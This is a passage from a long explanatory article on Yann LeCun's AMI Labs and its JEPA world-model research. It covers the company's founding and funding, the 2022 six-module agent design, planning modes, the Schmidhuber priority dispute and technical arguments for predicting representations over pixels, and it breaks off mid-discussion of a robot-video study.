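# The JEPA world-model research programme behind Yann LeCun's AMI Labs

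## What is AMI Labs, and what is it trying to build?

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) is an artificial intelligence research company headquartered in Paris. Its executive chairman is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and spent about twelve years at Meta. The company works on world models, which are systems that take the state of some part of the world and an action, and predict the resulting state. A robot could use a good world model to predict the result of a movement before making it.

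Most of the AI industry has put its money into large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. LeCun considers LLMs a dead end, as he explained in a talk at the RAISE conference in July 2026 (covered in Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in a 2022 paper on "autonomous machine intelligence". A JEPA predicts an abstract summary of what will happen, whereas an LLM predicts words and a video generator predicts pixels.

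### Founding, people and money

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and his new company, AMI Labs, was legally registered on 15 December. Four days later, Fortune (2025) reported that he had opened fundraising talks at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion and had picked Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health-technology startup Nabla, as chief executive.

AMI Labs publicly launched its name and mission in January 2026, according to *The AMI Labs Observatory*, The French Tech Journal's running tracker of the company's hires, investors and papers. The company previously went by PengyouCo (*pengyou* is Chinese for "friend", as *ami* is French). The tracker's dates need some care, because it lists LeCun as joining as executive chairman in February 2026, whereas Fortune had reported both the AMI name and his intended post in December 2025.

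In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion in a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the valuation at $3.5 billion before the new money, or about $4.5 billion with it, which would give the new investors a little under 23% of the company. They include the chip makers Nvidia and Samsung, Jeff Bezos's investment office and the funds Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital and HV Capital. Their share of the votes may differ, because the company's articles of association, updated in December 2025, provide for preference shares with ten times the voting rights of ordinary ones, as The French Tech Journal noted.

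The seed round was the largest any European startup had raised until then. AMI was less than three months old and had had little time to produce anything investors could inspect, so the price probably reflects their judgement of LeCun, his colleagues and their earlier research.

Besides LeCun and LeBrun, the company's website names Laurent Solly as chief operating officer, Saining Xie as chief science officer and Pascale Fung as chief research and innovation officer. Michael Rabbat, who worked on JEPA models at Meta, is vice-president for world models. The website also names Min Lin. The staff work from Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore.

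### Four aims

AMI Labs says on its website that it wants to build AI systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe.

LeCun (2026) gave more detail in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April. He wants AI systems to understand any environment or system, including living things, and to remember facts, the task at hand, past episodes and learned procedures. They should plan hierarchically, so that a plan for a trip to Paris includes getting to the airport, which in turn includes finding a taxi, and so on down to single movements. They should also manage new tasks "zero shot", meaning without any training on those tasks. For safety, they would search for actions that accomplish the task while respecting guardrails, which are limits that the designers build into the search.

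Most AI laboratories would endorse this list, and several already sell products with some form of memory and planning. AMI Labs differs in its view of the data and the method. Cameras and other sensors produce continuous, noisy data, much of it unpredictable, and AMI Labs argues that systems that try to reproduce all of it do not work well. LeCun's favourite industrial examples are machines with many sensors. He told the Brown audience that a modern turbofan engine has more than 1,000 and an Airbus A380 about 25,000. He hopes that a JEPA could learn from their readings how the whole machine behaves and how it would respond to a change.

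The company names industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as applications. LeCun went much further in the lecture, saying the long-run goal is to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". Neither the website nor the lecture gives a date or measurable milestone for any of the four aims, so progress towards them is hard to judge from outside.

### The basic ideas, with a falling glass

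*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of world-model research, opens with the question of what happens when someone knocks a glass off a table. A chatbot will answer with several hundred words on potential energy, elastic deformation and stress waves. A child of five or six will answer that the glass broke. The child has learned by watching things fall, while the chatbot has learned from text about falling. The same example can explain the few terms that everything else here depends on.

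A **neural network** is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions or billions of times.

People can write the right answers for training by hand, for instance by labelling thousands of video clips "glass breaks" or "glass survives", but this is slow and expensive. In **self-supervised learning**, the answers come from the data. The program hides one part of a recording, such as the second in which the glass lands, and trains the network to predict that part from the rest, so any video can be used without labels.

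A **large language model** (LLM) is a network trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. A **token** is a word or a piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. (Some models also cut images into coded pieces and treat these as tokens.) After "the glass slid off the table and", an LLM assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with a high one for "shattered" and a tiny one for "sang". Developers usually train the model further with feedback and with reinforcement learning, in which it receives a numerical reward for good answers.

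A single colour video frame of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and most of them describe details that don't affect what happens to the glass, such as the grain of the table or the light on the wall. An **encoder** is a network that turns such an input into a different list of numbers, often a much shorter one, called its **representation** or embedding. A useful representation captures what matters, such as where the glass is and how fast it is moving. Engineers don't specify what the numbers mean, so the encoder has to learn this in training.

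A **predictor** is a second network, which works on representations only. Write *x*ₜ for the frame at time *t*, *a*ₜ for the action at that moment (a push of the hand, say), and *s*ₜ for the representation. Then

*s*ₜ = Encoder(*x*ₜ)

*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = Predictor(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where the hat marks a prediction. Once the next frame arrives, the encoder computes its actual representation, and training reduces the distance between this and the predicted one. That pairing of an encoder with a predictor is a JEPA. A **generative model**, by contrast, produces the data itself. For the glass it would have to draw the next frames in full, down to the position of each shard, and no amount of training will reveal where every shard is going to land.

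When the predictor receives an action as well as a state, the pair works as a **world model** that the system can use to plan. The system predicts what would happen if it pushed the glass, left it alone or moved it to the middle of the table. It compares each predicted outcome with a goal, such as an intact glass, and carries out the action whose outcome comes closest.

### What "world model" means, and to whom

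The last of these terms is the least clearly defined. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs in San Francisco, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". LeCun has complained that it is becoming a buzzword. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quoted both of them and observed that people tend to define the term by what they hope to build, such as a robot or a more interactive video game.

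The idea of a world model is much older than the companies now working on it. AI researchers usually trace it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets a person try out alternatives before choosing one. 蒋 also credits Craik with a blunter version, that our ideas die in our place. LeCun prefers to trace the idea to engineering. In the Brown lecture he pointed to optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system to minimize a chosen quantity, and to a 1962 procedure that uses a model of the system to improve a sequence of control actions step by step.

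LeCun's own definition is close to both. He defines a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation space, without every detail. He would also like it to be differentiable, which would let a planner calculate how a small change in the action would alter the outcome and adjust the plan. He said a world model should not be a world simulator, a digital twin (a detailed software copy of a particular machine or site), a generative model or a video generation system.

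This excludes much of what other companies call world models. World Labs, for example, starts from an image or a written description and generates a three-dimensional scene out of millions of tiny particles, using a technique called Gaussian splatting. VentureBeat compared this technique with JEPA in March 2026. A viewer can look at the table from any side, but the scene by itself does not contain a prediction of what happens to the glass when somebody pushes it. The two camps are closer in their stated ambitions, since Li's description of what world models learn includes how objects respond to force.

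Some researchers also use "world model" to mean an internal map that a network may form while learning something else. 蒋 describes a 2024 study of a language model that learned from turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes but did badly as soon as it had to take a detour, which suggests that it had no usable map of the streets. In this sense of the term, an experiment can settle whether a particular LLM has a world model.

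The choice of definition affects what counts as success. A video generator does well if its pictures look right, while LeCun's kind of world model does well if the plans made with it work, even if it produces no pictures. In September 2026 the chip maker AMD bought World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, according to Business AM's *AMD renforce sa stratégie en matière d'IA avec l'acquisition de World Labs* (2026). This is more than twice the value that investors had put on AMI in March, but LeCun would not call World Labs' technology a world model, so the price is very little evidence about the prospects of JEPA.

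Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has a more basic worry, which 蒋 also reports. She thinks "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI systems lack, and that researchers have not established what such a model should contain or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence its advocates expect. LeCun's definition answers the first question reasonably well, but the second has to be settled empirically.

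### Products, partners and papers

AMI has disclosed more about its research than about its business. Its website lists fields of use but no product, and the company has presented itself as a research organisation that may need around five years to bring something to market. Its first announced partner is Nabla, whose software listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. VentureBeat described the partnership's purpose as simulating the complexity of healthcare operations and reducing staff's mental load. The partnership is weak evidence of outside demand because LeBrun founded Nabla and moved from there to run AMI.

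AMI Labs has promised to work with the academic community "via open publications and open source", which outsiders can check. For most of 2026, however, it was difficult to tell whether the company was keeping this promise, because most of the papers that journalists linked to it came from elsewhere.

Much of the best-known work comes from Meta. Before AMI existed, LeCun and his colleagues at Meta developed I-JEPA, an image model, in 2023 and V-JEPA 2, a video model with a version that plans robot movements, in 2025. When LeCun presented the main training methods at Brown, he credited several of them to "AMI Labs team members". The credit is accurate about the people, but the links on the same slide lead mostly to Meta's pages and code. In the same talk, he used the present tense to explain how "AMI Labs' agentic systems" work, then illustrated robot planning with V-JEPA 2 and DINO-WM, a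 world model from 2024.

A second body of work comes from LeCun's academic collaborators, above all Randall Balestriero, a professor at Brown. He and LeCun published LeJEPA, a simplified way to train these models, in November 2025, a month before AMI's registration, and Balestriero's university group hosts the code. Press coverage tends to group such work with the company's own. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), for instance, mentions AMI's billion dollars in its headline and treats a set of "late-May preprints" as the test of the bet, but it describes those preprints as coming from LeCun's "circle".

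H-JEPA, the first clear case of AMI research, appeared on 5 October 2026. It stacks several world models, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below and gives it subgoals. All five authors list AMI as their affiliation, and they released code with the paper. The lead author, Wancong Zhang, is a doctoral student of LeCun's at New York University who joined AMI as an intern in May. The others are Rabbat, Balestriero, Basile Terver and LeCun. The French Tech Journal noted that the shared affiliation was unusual and grouped the paper with two others from the same week. RoboJEPA enlarges JEPA predictors to 8 billion weights and trains them across several types of robot. The other, a theoretical paper, examines why simple next-step prediction can fail in robot control. These papers lend some support to AMI's promise of open publication, at least for research, though the promise would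 be better tested if AMI had a product to protect.

The same October update recorded two new staff members, a vice-president of finance and a founding scientist for self-supervised learning. It also left Balestriero's position unclear. Several recent papers list him as an AMI researcher, though he had not announced a move. On 29 October, he and LeCun posted a paper that was the most widely discussed result of the autumn. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, they report that a small model with the right training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. Whether to credit that work to the company, the university or both depends partly on which affiliation one counts.

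## What did LeCun propose in 2022?

The design behind AMI Labs dates from June 2022, when LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and posted a long position paper on OpenReview, where researchers comment on each other's drafts. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) opens by comparing a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with self-driving systems, which are still less reliable despite vast amounts of data from expert drivers and millions of simulated trials. LeCun still uses this comparison in his talks. He argues that the teenager already has a world model, and so doesn't have to skid off a road to find out what happens when a car takes a bend too fast.

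LeCun wanted a machine that learns mostly by watching, because trials in the real world are slow and sometimes dangerous. He also wanted it to plan at several levels of detail and to reason in a way that fits how neural networks are trained, which is by gradually reducing their errors. The paper reports no experiments. LeCun wrote that almost all of its ideas had appeared elsewhere and that he was proposing a way to fit them together. In a ZDNET interview later that year, *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he compared existing AI to a ladder and his goal to the moon. He said he could offer the basic principles of a rocket, but not the details of how to build one.

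### The six modules

The proposed agent has six parts.

| Module | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | The task, and the outputs of all the other modules | Settings that adapt the other modules to the task |
| Perception | Signals from cameras and other sensors | A representation of the current state of the world |
| World model | A state and a proposed sequence of actions | Predicted future states, and estimates of anything the sensors missed |
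| Cost | A current or predicted state | A single number for how bad that state is for the agent |
| Short-term memory | States, their times and their costs | Stored states and costs, when another module needs them |
| Actor | The current state, and the predicted cost of each proposal | Proposed action sequences, and the action that the agent carries out |

LeCun assumed that every module, not only the world model, would be differentiable. The actor can then calculate how each action affects the final cost and use the result to improve a plan with much less trial and error.

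The agent has only one world model, which the configurator adjusts for each task. This saves hardware and lets the agent use what it learned in one task for another, but the agent can plan only one thing at a time. LeCun suspects that people have the same limitation for the same reason.

The memory also records the state of the world. When someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, the system can update only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms.

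The cost module determines what the agent tries to do. LeCun split it into an intrinsic cost (IC), which the designers fix, and a trainable critic (TC). Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

*C*(*s*) = *u*₁IC₁(*s*) + … + *u*ₖICₖ(*s*) + *v*₁TC₁(*s*) + … + *v*ₘTCₘ(*s*)

The intrinsic terms are the machine's equivalent of pain, hunger and instinct. For a robot they might penalize excessive force on a joint, dangerous heat or a low battery. They could also reward standing up, exploring unfamiliar situations or being around people, and make human pain unpleasant to the robot.

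The critic estimates what the intrinsic cost will be later on. It learns from the memory, by taking an old state *s*ₜ, looking up the intrinsic cost the agent recorded *k* steps afterwards, and reducing the error

(IC(*s*ₜ₊ₖ) − TC(*s*ₜ))²

A robot on the far side of a warehouse with a half-full battery has no problem yet, but a trained critic would give this state a high cost if similar states had usually led to a flat battery. The planner can then account for the distant future without simulating all of it.

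LeCun argued that neither learning nor outside interference should change the intrinsic cost, because the agent might otherwise drift towards bad behaviour. But the configurator sets the weights *u* as well as *v*, so it can still strengthen or weaken a fixed drive. He warned that adjusting these weights in elaborate ways could make the basic drives, including any safety terms, hard to control. He also speculated that such agents would inevitably have something like emotions, with pain coming from the intrinsic cost and fear from the critic's predictions.

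### One decision, made twice

Suppose a robot clearing a dinner table has to pick up a plate behind a full wine glass. LeCun described two ways for the robot to choose its movement. He modelled them on psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking ("System 1") and slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2").

In Mode 1 the agent reacts. The encoder produces the current state *s*₀, and a policy, which is a network that maps states directly to actions, produces the movement:

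*a*₀ = Policy(*s*₀)

This takes a single pass through the networks. The agent may later compare the world model's prediction with what happened and learn from the difference, but it doesn't use the model to choose an action. If the policy has learned to reach straight for plates, the arm will probably hit the glass.

Improving a policy from its costs alone is also hard, because the movement affects the cost only through the real world, which nobody can differentiate. The robot would have to try many slightly different movements and see which ones turned out well, breaking some glasses in the process.

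In Mode 2 the agent plans:

1. The encoder produces *s*₀, as before.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as a straight reach across the table.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action, feeding every prediction back in to make the next: *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = Predictor(*ŝ*ₜ, *a*ₜ). A few steps in, the predicted glass has fallen over.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores: *F* = *C*(*ŝ*₁) + *C*(*ŝ*₂) + … + *C*(*ŝ*ₜ), where *t* is now the last step of the plan. The spilt wine makes *F* large.
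5. The actor changes the sequence to reduce *F*, and repeats the prediction and scoring until it finds a cheap plan, such as lifting the arm over the glass.
6. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, takes a new image and plans again.
7. The memory stores the states and costs, which the critic can later learn from.

Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control (MPC). In traditional MPC, people write the equations and the cost function, whereas LeCun's agent learns its world model and part of its cost function.

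The steps above assume that each action has one predictable result. LeCun gave the predictor an extra input *z*, called a latent variable, to represent whatever the agent can't know in advance. His example is a car approaching a fork, where *z* indicates whether it will go left or right. If *z* has two possible values at every step, a plan of 20 steps has more than a million possible futures, so the planner has to sample them or discard the less promising ones.

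Planning is slow and occupies the agent's only world model, so LeCun proposed training a policy to choose the planned actions directly. The agent solves a task many times in Mode 2 and records the best action it found, *ǎ*ₜ, in each state *s*ₜ. It then trains the policy to reduce the difference between Policy(*s*ₜ) and *ǎ*ₜ. Eventually the robot reaches over glasses without simulating anything. The trained policy can also speed up later planning by supplying the first guess in step 2. The policy can only be as good as the plans it learned from, so a mistake in the world model would end up in the policy too.

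### What he specified, and what exists now

The paper is very uneven in its detail. About 21 of the 48 pages before the references deal with the world model, which LeCun considered the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. In those pages he defined the JEPA mathematically and gave four requirements for training it: (1) the input's representation should contain as much information as possible, (2) so should the target's, (3) the target's representation should be easy to predict from the input's, and (4) the prediction should rely as little as possible on *z*. He also named an existing training method, VICReg, that could meet the first two.

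LeCun only sketched other parts of the proposal. He suggested several ways to limit the information in *z* but didn't know which was best, and he left the actor's search method open. He drew a two-level system for hierarchical planning, but the first open question he listed was whether anyone could build a hierarchical JEPA and train it on video.

LeCun gave the configurator little more than a page. He suggested that it could control a transformer (the type of network used in LLMs) by feeding it extra tokens. He called the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and didn't explain how it would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals. This is a large gap, because the design relies on the configurator for much of the work of figuring out, for example, that clearing a table means stacking the plates, scraping off the leftovers and leaving the glass of a guest who is still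 drinking.

Researchers have since built the parts that LeCun described most fully. Meta presented its 2023 image model, *I-JEPA*, as the first based on a key component of his vision. I-JEPA has an encoder and a predictor but does not take actions as input. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 added actions and planning. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, trains the encoder and an action-conditioned predictor together. It has roughly 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor, according to DeSegur's blog history of world models, *The Eighty-Year Argument*. AMI's H-JEPA followed in October with several levels of prediction.

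The cost modules of these systems are much simpler than the one in the paper. LeWorldModel, for instance, receives an image of the desired result and searches for actions that bring its predicted state close to that image. DeSegur points out that this leaves out intrinsic motivation, since a person supplies the goal each time. None of the systems whose results LeCun presented at Brown in April 2026 has a configurator, built-in drives or a policy distilled from its own plans. Perception, the world model and Mode 2 planning therefore exist in fairly small working versions, but the complete agent is still mostly a design.

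### Where the ideas came from

LeCun credits the general idea to Craik's 1943 proposal. The psychologist Edward Tolman provided experimental support in 1948. His rats took shortcuts they had never used, as if they had a map of the maze.

The planning method comes from optimal control. At Brown, LeCun showed a 1962 procedure that he attributes to Kelley and Bryson. An engineer starts with a rough sequence of control actions and runs the model forward to see the result. The engineer then calculates backwards through time how much each action contributed to the cost, and adjusts them all. Training a neural network involves nearly the same backward calculation, from the output to the weights, and LeCun published a paper on the connection in 1988. Mode 2 with gradients is close to the 1962 procedure, with a learned network in place of the engineer's equations.

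Researchers were already making that substitution around 1990. Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow trained one network to predict how a truck would move and used it to train a second network to back the truck up. Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart generalized the approach in 1992. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a pair of recurrent networks (networks that retain information from earlier inputs), a controller and a world model that the controller uses to test actions in simulation.

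DeSegur says both lines of work went mostly dormant for about 25 years, because computers were too slow and long chains of predictions made training unstable. They revived around 2018, when David Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a world model's predictions. Most systems of that period still learned by reconstructing images, a step LeCun proposed to drop.

### Schmidhuber's complaint

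Schmidhuber, who now works at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, objected within weeks that the paper "rehashes but does not cite essential work of 1990-2015", much of it his own. In a March 2026 note called "Who invented JEPA?", he argued that JEPA is essentially identical to Predictability Maximization (PMAX), a method he published with his student Daniel Prelinger in 1992.

Schmidhuber is right about the citations. LeCun cites only two of his works, both 2018 papers with Ha. LeCun credits Jordan, Rumelhart, Narendra and others for neural world models in the early 1990s, so a reader would not learn that Schmidhuber had worked on them in 1990. LeCun also does not cite Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015), which combined controllers trained by reinforcement learning with recurrent world models. He omits other researchers' work too, including Nguyen and Widrow's truck paper, which he later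 used as evidence that others had come before Schmidhuber.

The comparison with PMAX is the most serious part of the complaint. Schmidhuber makes it in Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*. In the simplest version of PMAX, one network compresses an input into an internal representation, and a second network learns to predict that representation from a different but related input. The first network also learns to make its representation easier to predict without losing too much information about its own input. Apart from the role of *z*, this is very close to LeCun's training requirements. The simplest version reconstructs its input, which LeCun wants to avoid, but the 1992 paper also covers versions that preserve information by other means, including one that keeps the variance of the representation high, as VICReg does.

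LeCun's history of the field makes the omission more awkward. He names a 1992 method by Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton as the first in JEPA's family of non-contrastive methods, which don't train on deliberately mismatched pairs. Schmidhuber and Prelinger tested PMAX against Becker and Hinton's approach on a stereo vision task and report that PMAX did better.

In his defence, LeCun told ZDNET that he was "not claiming any priority on most of what I wrote", and that having an idea is far from making it work on a real problem, explaining why it works and deploying it. Schmidhuber replied that inventors should get credit for inventing and popularizers for popularizing, and pointed out that LeCun's paper has a list of "main original contributions". In April 2026, after the Brown lecture revived the argument, LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that neither of them had invented world models. He has also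 joked that he invented everything, because he wrote down *f*(*x*) = 0 in high school and every theory is a special case of it.

The LinkedIn reply is correct about world models, but it doesn't answer the point about PMAX, a particular way of training two networks. PMAX is directly relevant to one of the four contributions LeCun listed, a family of methods for learning representations that are both informative and predictable. It has little to do with the other three, which are the overall architecture, the hierarchical JEPA and its use for planning under uncertainty. DeSegur notes that Schmidhuber's group never developed PMAX into a controller for an agent that acts in the world. "Essentially identical" therefore describes the core training principle reasonably well, but not the whole proposal. A citation in the later JEPA papers could have settled much of this, but by DeSegur's account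 I-JEPA, V-JEPA, LeJEPA and LeWorldModel don't cite PMAX.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, made a separate complaint in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022). He said that LeCun's criticisms of current AI repeated Marcus's own 2018 paper, which LeCun had dismissed at the time as "mostly wrong". His complaint was about LeCun's diagnosis of current AI, not the architecture LeCun proposed.

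### From position paper to company plan

LeCun has kept the 2022 design but changed how he presents it. In slides from July 2023, LeCun (2023) showed the same modules under the name "Objective-Driven AI". In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) added "steerable and safe" to the aims. At Brown in April 2026, he called the design AMI's "long-term vision", a complete cognitive architecture built around a world model, and cited the 2022 paper as its source.

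What drives the agent has changed most since 2022. The 2022 abstract described behaviour driven by intrinsic motivation, with curiosity and social drives among the examples. At Brown, LeCun described an agent that searches for actions that accomplish a given task, subject to guardrails. This design better suits a company whose customers will want to set the goals themselves, and it needs much less of the original cost module.

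Reactive behaviour has also lost the role it had in the 2022 design, where Mode 1, the reactive mode, was half of the system and the part where skills ended up. In the Brown lecture, LeCun described "System 1" as how LLM-based agents work "(or don't work)" and planning as how AMI's systems work. He still allows some reinforcement learning, but only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted result.

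In the 2022 paper, LeCun wrote about machines that learn like animals and people, and he matched the modules to regions of the brain. By 2026 he was considering a wider range of applications, asking whether hierarchical JEPAs could provide causal models of any complex system, including human cells and organs.

LeCun has become more hostile to LLMs as they have improved. In 2022 he told ZDNET that they might be a component of a future intelligent system. In a September 2026 keynote at the European Conference on Computer Vision, covered in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he advised researchers to stop working on them. Part of the 2022 paper's case against LLMs is now out of date. LeCun wrote that it was "essentially impossible" to specify a goal dynamically in such a model, but developers of LLM agents now do this routinely. He opened the Brown lecture by asking why AI that can write code, pass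 the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad still can't clear the dinner table.

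## Why predict representations instead of pixels or tokens?

LeCun's case for JEPA starts from the limits of prediction. Nobody can say in advance what every pixel of every future video frame will be. LeCun (2022) gave the examples of the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond. A robot that has to cross the room doesn't need to know these things anyway. His argument runs roughly as follows:

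1. Much of what a camera or other sensor will record next is unpredictable.
2. A model that has to produce every detail spends much of its capacity on details it can't get right.
3. An encoder can leave those details out, so the predictor never has to deal with them.
4. The information that remains is what a planner needs.

LeCun doesn't apply this argument to text. In the Brown lecture, he said that generative prediction "works great for text". An LLM can compute a probability for every possible next token, but there are too many possible video frames to do the same for each one. If each of the 196,608 numbers in a small colour frame can take 256 values, the number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits.

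Developers can get around this by cutting frames into tokens and predicting them one at a time. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works on world models, lists 37 models that generate the future piece by piece, some of them in real time. LeCun therefore goes too far when he states in his slides that token-based models "simply do not work" with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data. The dispute is over whether such models are a good basis for planning.

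### The loss, and what "energy" means

Take two parts of a recording, *x* and *y*. They could be one second of video and the next, or a picture with a hole in it and the missing piece. A JEPA learns by reducing

*D*(*P*(*E*(*x*), *z*), *E*(*y*))

where

- *E* is the encoder (LeCun also allows a separate encoder for *y*, which could then be sound while *x* is video);
- *P* is the predictor;
- *z* is information about *y* that *x* does not contain;
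- *D* is a measure of distance, such as the sum of the squared differences.

In some models *z* is known. Meta's first video model, V-JEPA, learns by filling in hidden blocks of a video, and *z* gives the predictor their positions. In other models *z* is a latent variable, like the left or right turn in LeCun's example of the car at a fork.

A generative model needs a decoder, *G*, which turns the prediction back into data. It learns by reducing

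*D*(*G*(*P*(*E*(*x*), *z*)), *y*)

Here *y* appears in its raw form, so every pixel contributes to the loss. In the JEPA loss *y* appears only as *E*(*y*), and training changes both the encoder *E* and the predictor *P*. The loss can therefore fall because the predictor has improved or because the encoder has stopped recording something unpredictable.

A joint embedding without a predictor is simpler still. It reduces *D*(*E*(*x*), *E*(*y*)), which pushes the two representations to be equal. This works well for two altered copies of one photograph, where only the crop or the colours differ, but badly for moving scenes. If a ball rolls from left to right, the encoder can make the "before" and "after" representations equal only by dropping the ball's position. A predictor allows the representation to change over time as long as it changes predictably.

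LeCun calls the prediction error the **energy** of the pair:

*F*(*x*, *y*) = the smallest value of *D*(*P*(*E*(*x*), *z*), *E*(*y*)) over all allowed values of *z*

Energy is a score of how badly *x* and *y* fit together. A clip of the car on either branch has low energy, because some value of *z* fits it. A clip of the car in the field between the branches has high energy whatever *z* is. Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to add up to 1 over every possible clip, so the model can score one future without accounting for all the others.

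### A ball that ends on the left or the right

Suppose a ball rolls onto a ridge and ends at −1 or +1 with equal chance. A model has to predict its final position and learns from the squared error. If it predicts *p*, its expected loss is

½(*p* − 1)² + ½(*p* + 1)² = *p*² + 1

The best prediction is *p* = 0, with an expected loss of 1, although the ball never ends at 0. The same averaging over pixels produces a blurred image with a faint ball on each side. LeCun and two colleagues published work on such blurry predictions in 2016, and he still cites them in lectures as evidence against predicting pixels.

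Now let the encoder keep only the distance from the centre, *E*(*y*) = |*y*|. Both outcomes have the representation 1, the predictor outputs 1, and the loss is 0. A latent variable also solves the problem. If the model predicts the position but *z* can be −1 or +1, the predictor can output *z*, and one of the two values will always be right. The energies of three possible end points are then:

| Model | Ball at −1 | Ball at 0 | Ball at +1 |
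|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the position, without *z* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicts the position, with *z* = −1 or +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoder keeps only the distance from the centre | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoder outputs a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model without *z* has its lowest energy at the one place the ball never goes. The latent variable and the distance encoder give identical scores, so the blur comes from forcing the model to give a single answer, and predicting representations is only one way to avoid it. The values of *z* must be limited, however, because if *z* could be any number, the predictor could copy it to the output and every end point would have an energy of 0.

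The constant encoder also has a loss of 0, even though it has learned nothing. You can't tell it from the useful encoder by the loss alone, so every JEPA needs a way to prevent this collapse, which the next section explains. The distance encoder, although adequate for a robot that only has to know whether the ball has left the ridge, is useless for a robot that has to catch the ball.

### Do modern generators still blur?

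Diffusion models mostly avoid blending possible outcomes into a blurry average. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it reaches a single picture, and different noise leads to a different picture. If a ball could equally well go left or right, the model would draw it on the left in about half of its runs and on the right in the others. LeCun's slides list diffusion among the methods that sample a latent variable. The results can be very realistic. Wang and colleagues cite a study of a generated version of the video game *Doom*, in which only 58–60% of participants could tell its screenshots from real ones.

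A JEPA can also average possible futures. If its encoder keeps the ball's position and its predictor gives a single answer, that answer will again be 0, but in representation space. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, point out that this pulls a planner towards a representation "that no future occupies". They replaced the usual predictor with one that learns by removing noise from representations, much as a diffusion model does with images. In a test where the robot's actions did not determine the outcome, the new planner reached the goal in 86% of cases, compared with 38% for a planner that measured the distance to a single predicted representation. JEPA's designers can therefore avoid averaging in the same way as generative models do, and probably should in environments like this one.

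The distinction between predicting pixels and predicting representations has also become less sharp. Scardecchia and Yang (2026) explain in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* that nearly all video world models now compress each frame into a shorter code, predict the next code and decode it into a picture. The compression comes from an autoencoder, which is an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input. These models therefore predict representations too, but their representations must contain enough information to redraw the frame.

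So the blur argument applies only to a kind of generator that few people still build. The argument about wasted capacity is stronger, because a model that produces a sharp picture of a pond still has to generate thousands of ripples it can't predict.

### Is reconstruction the problem?

An autoencoder with limited capacity records whatever varies most in its data, since that reduces its error most. If the largest variation is irrelevant, it leaves out useful information. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025), Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues analysed this problem mathematically for linear models that learn from altered copies of their data. They found that reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant features are weak, because the alterations don't have to be chosen as carefully, and that joint embedding is preferable when those features are strong. This conclusion is more limited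 than LeCun's advice to abandon generative models, even though his frequent collaborator Balestriero co-wrote the paper.

Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, looked more closely at how models lose the useful part of their input. They built an artificial system that mixed a hidden signal and a distractor, each made of four numbers, into 20 observed numbers, which each model had to compress into four. As they strengthened the distractor, a standard autoencoder lost the signal entirely, while a JEPA kept it.

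JEPA's apparent advantage came from the autoencoder's code being too short. Principal component analysis, a classical method that ranks patterns by how much they vary, showed that the signal was still there but had moved from the first four components to the next four. The researchers then built an autoencoder with a longer code, used all of it for reconstruction, and let a trainable gate select the four most predictable features. It matched or beat the JEPA, though it had some trouble when there was no noise. The system is linear and tiny, so the result may not carry over to video, but it shows that a model can reconstruct its input and still find the predictable part.

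Scardecchia and Yang reached a similar conclusion with real robot videos. They further trained several versions of an existing image autoencoder until all reproduced frames equally well. They trained one version only to reconstruct frames, and another also to make the next frame's code easy to predict from the current code and the robot's action. They then trained the same video generator on each.

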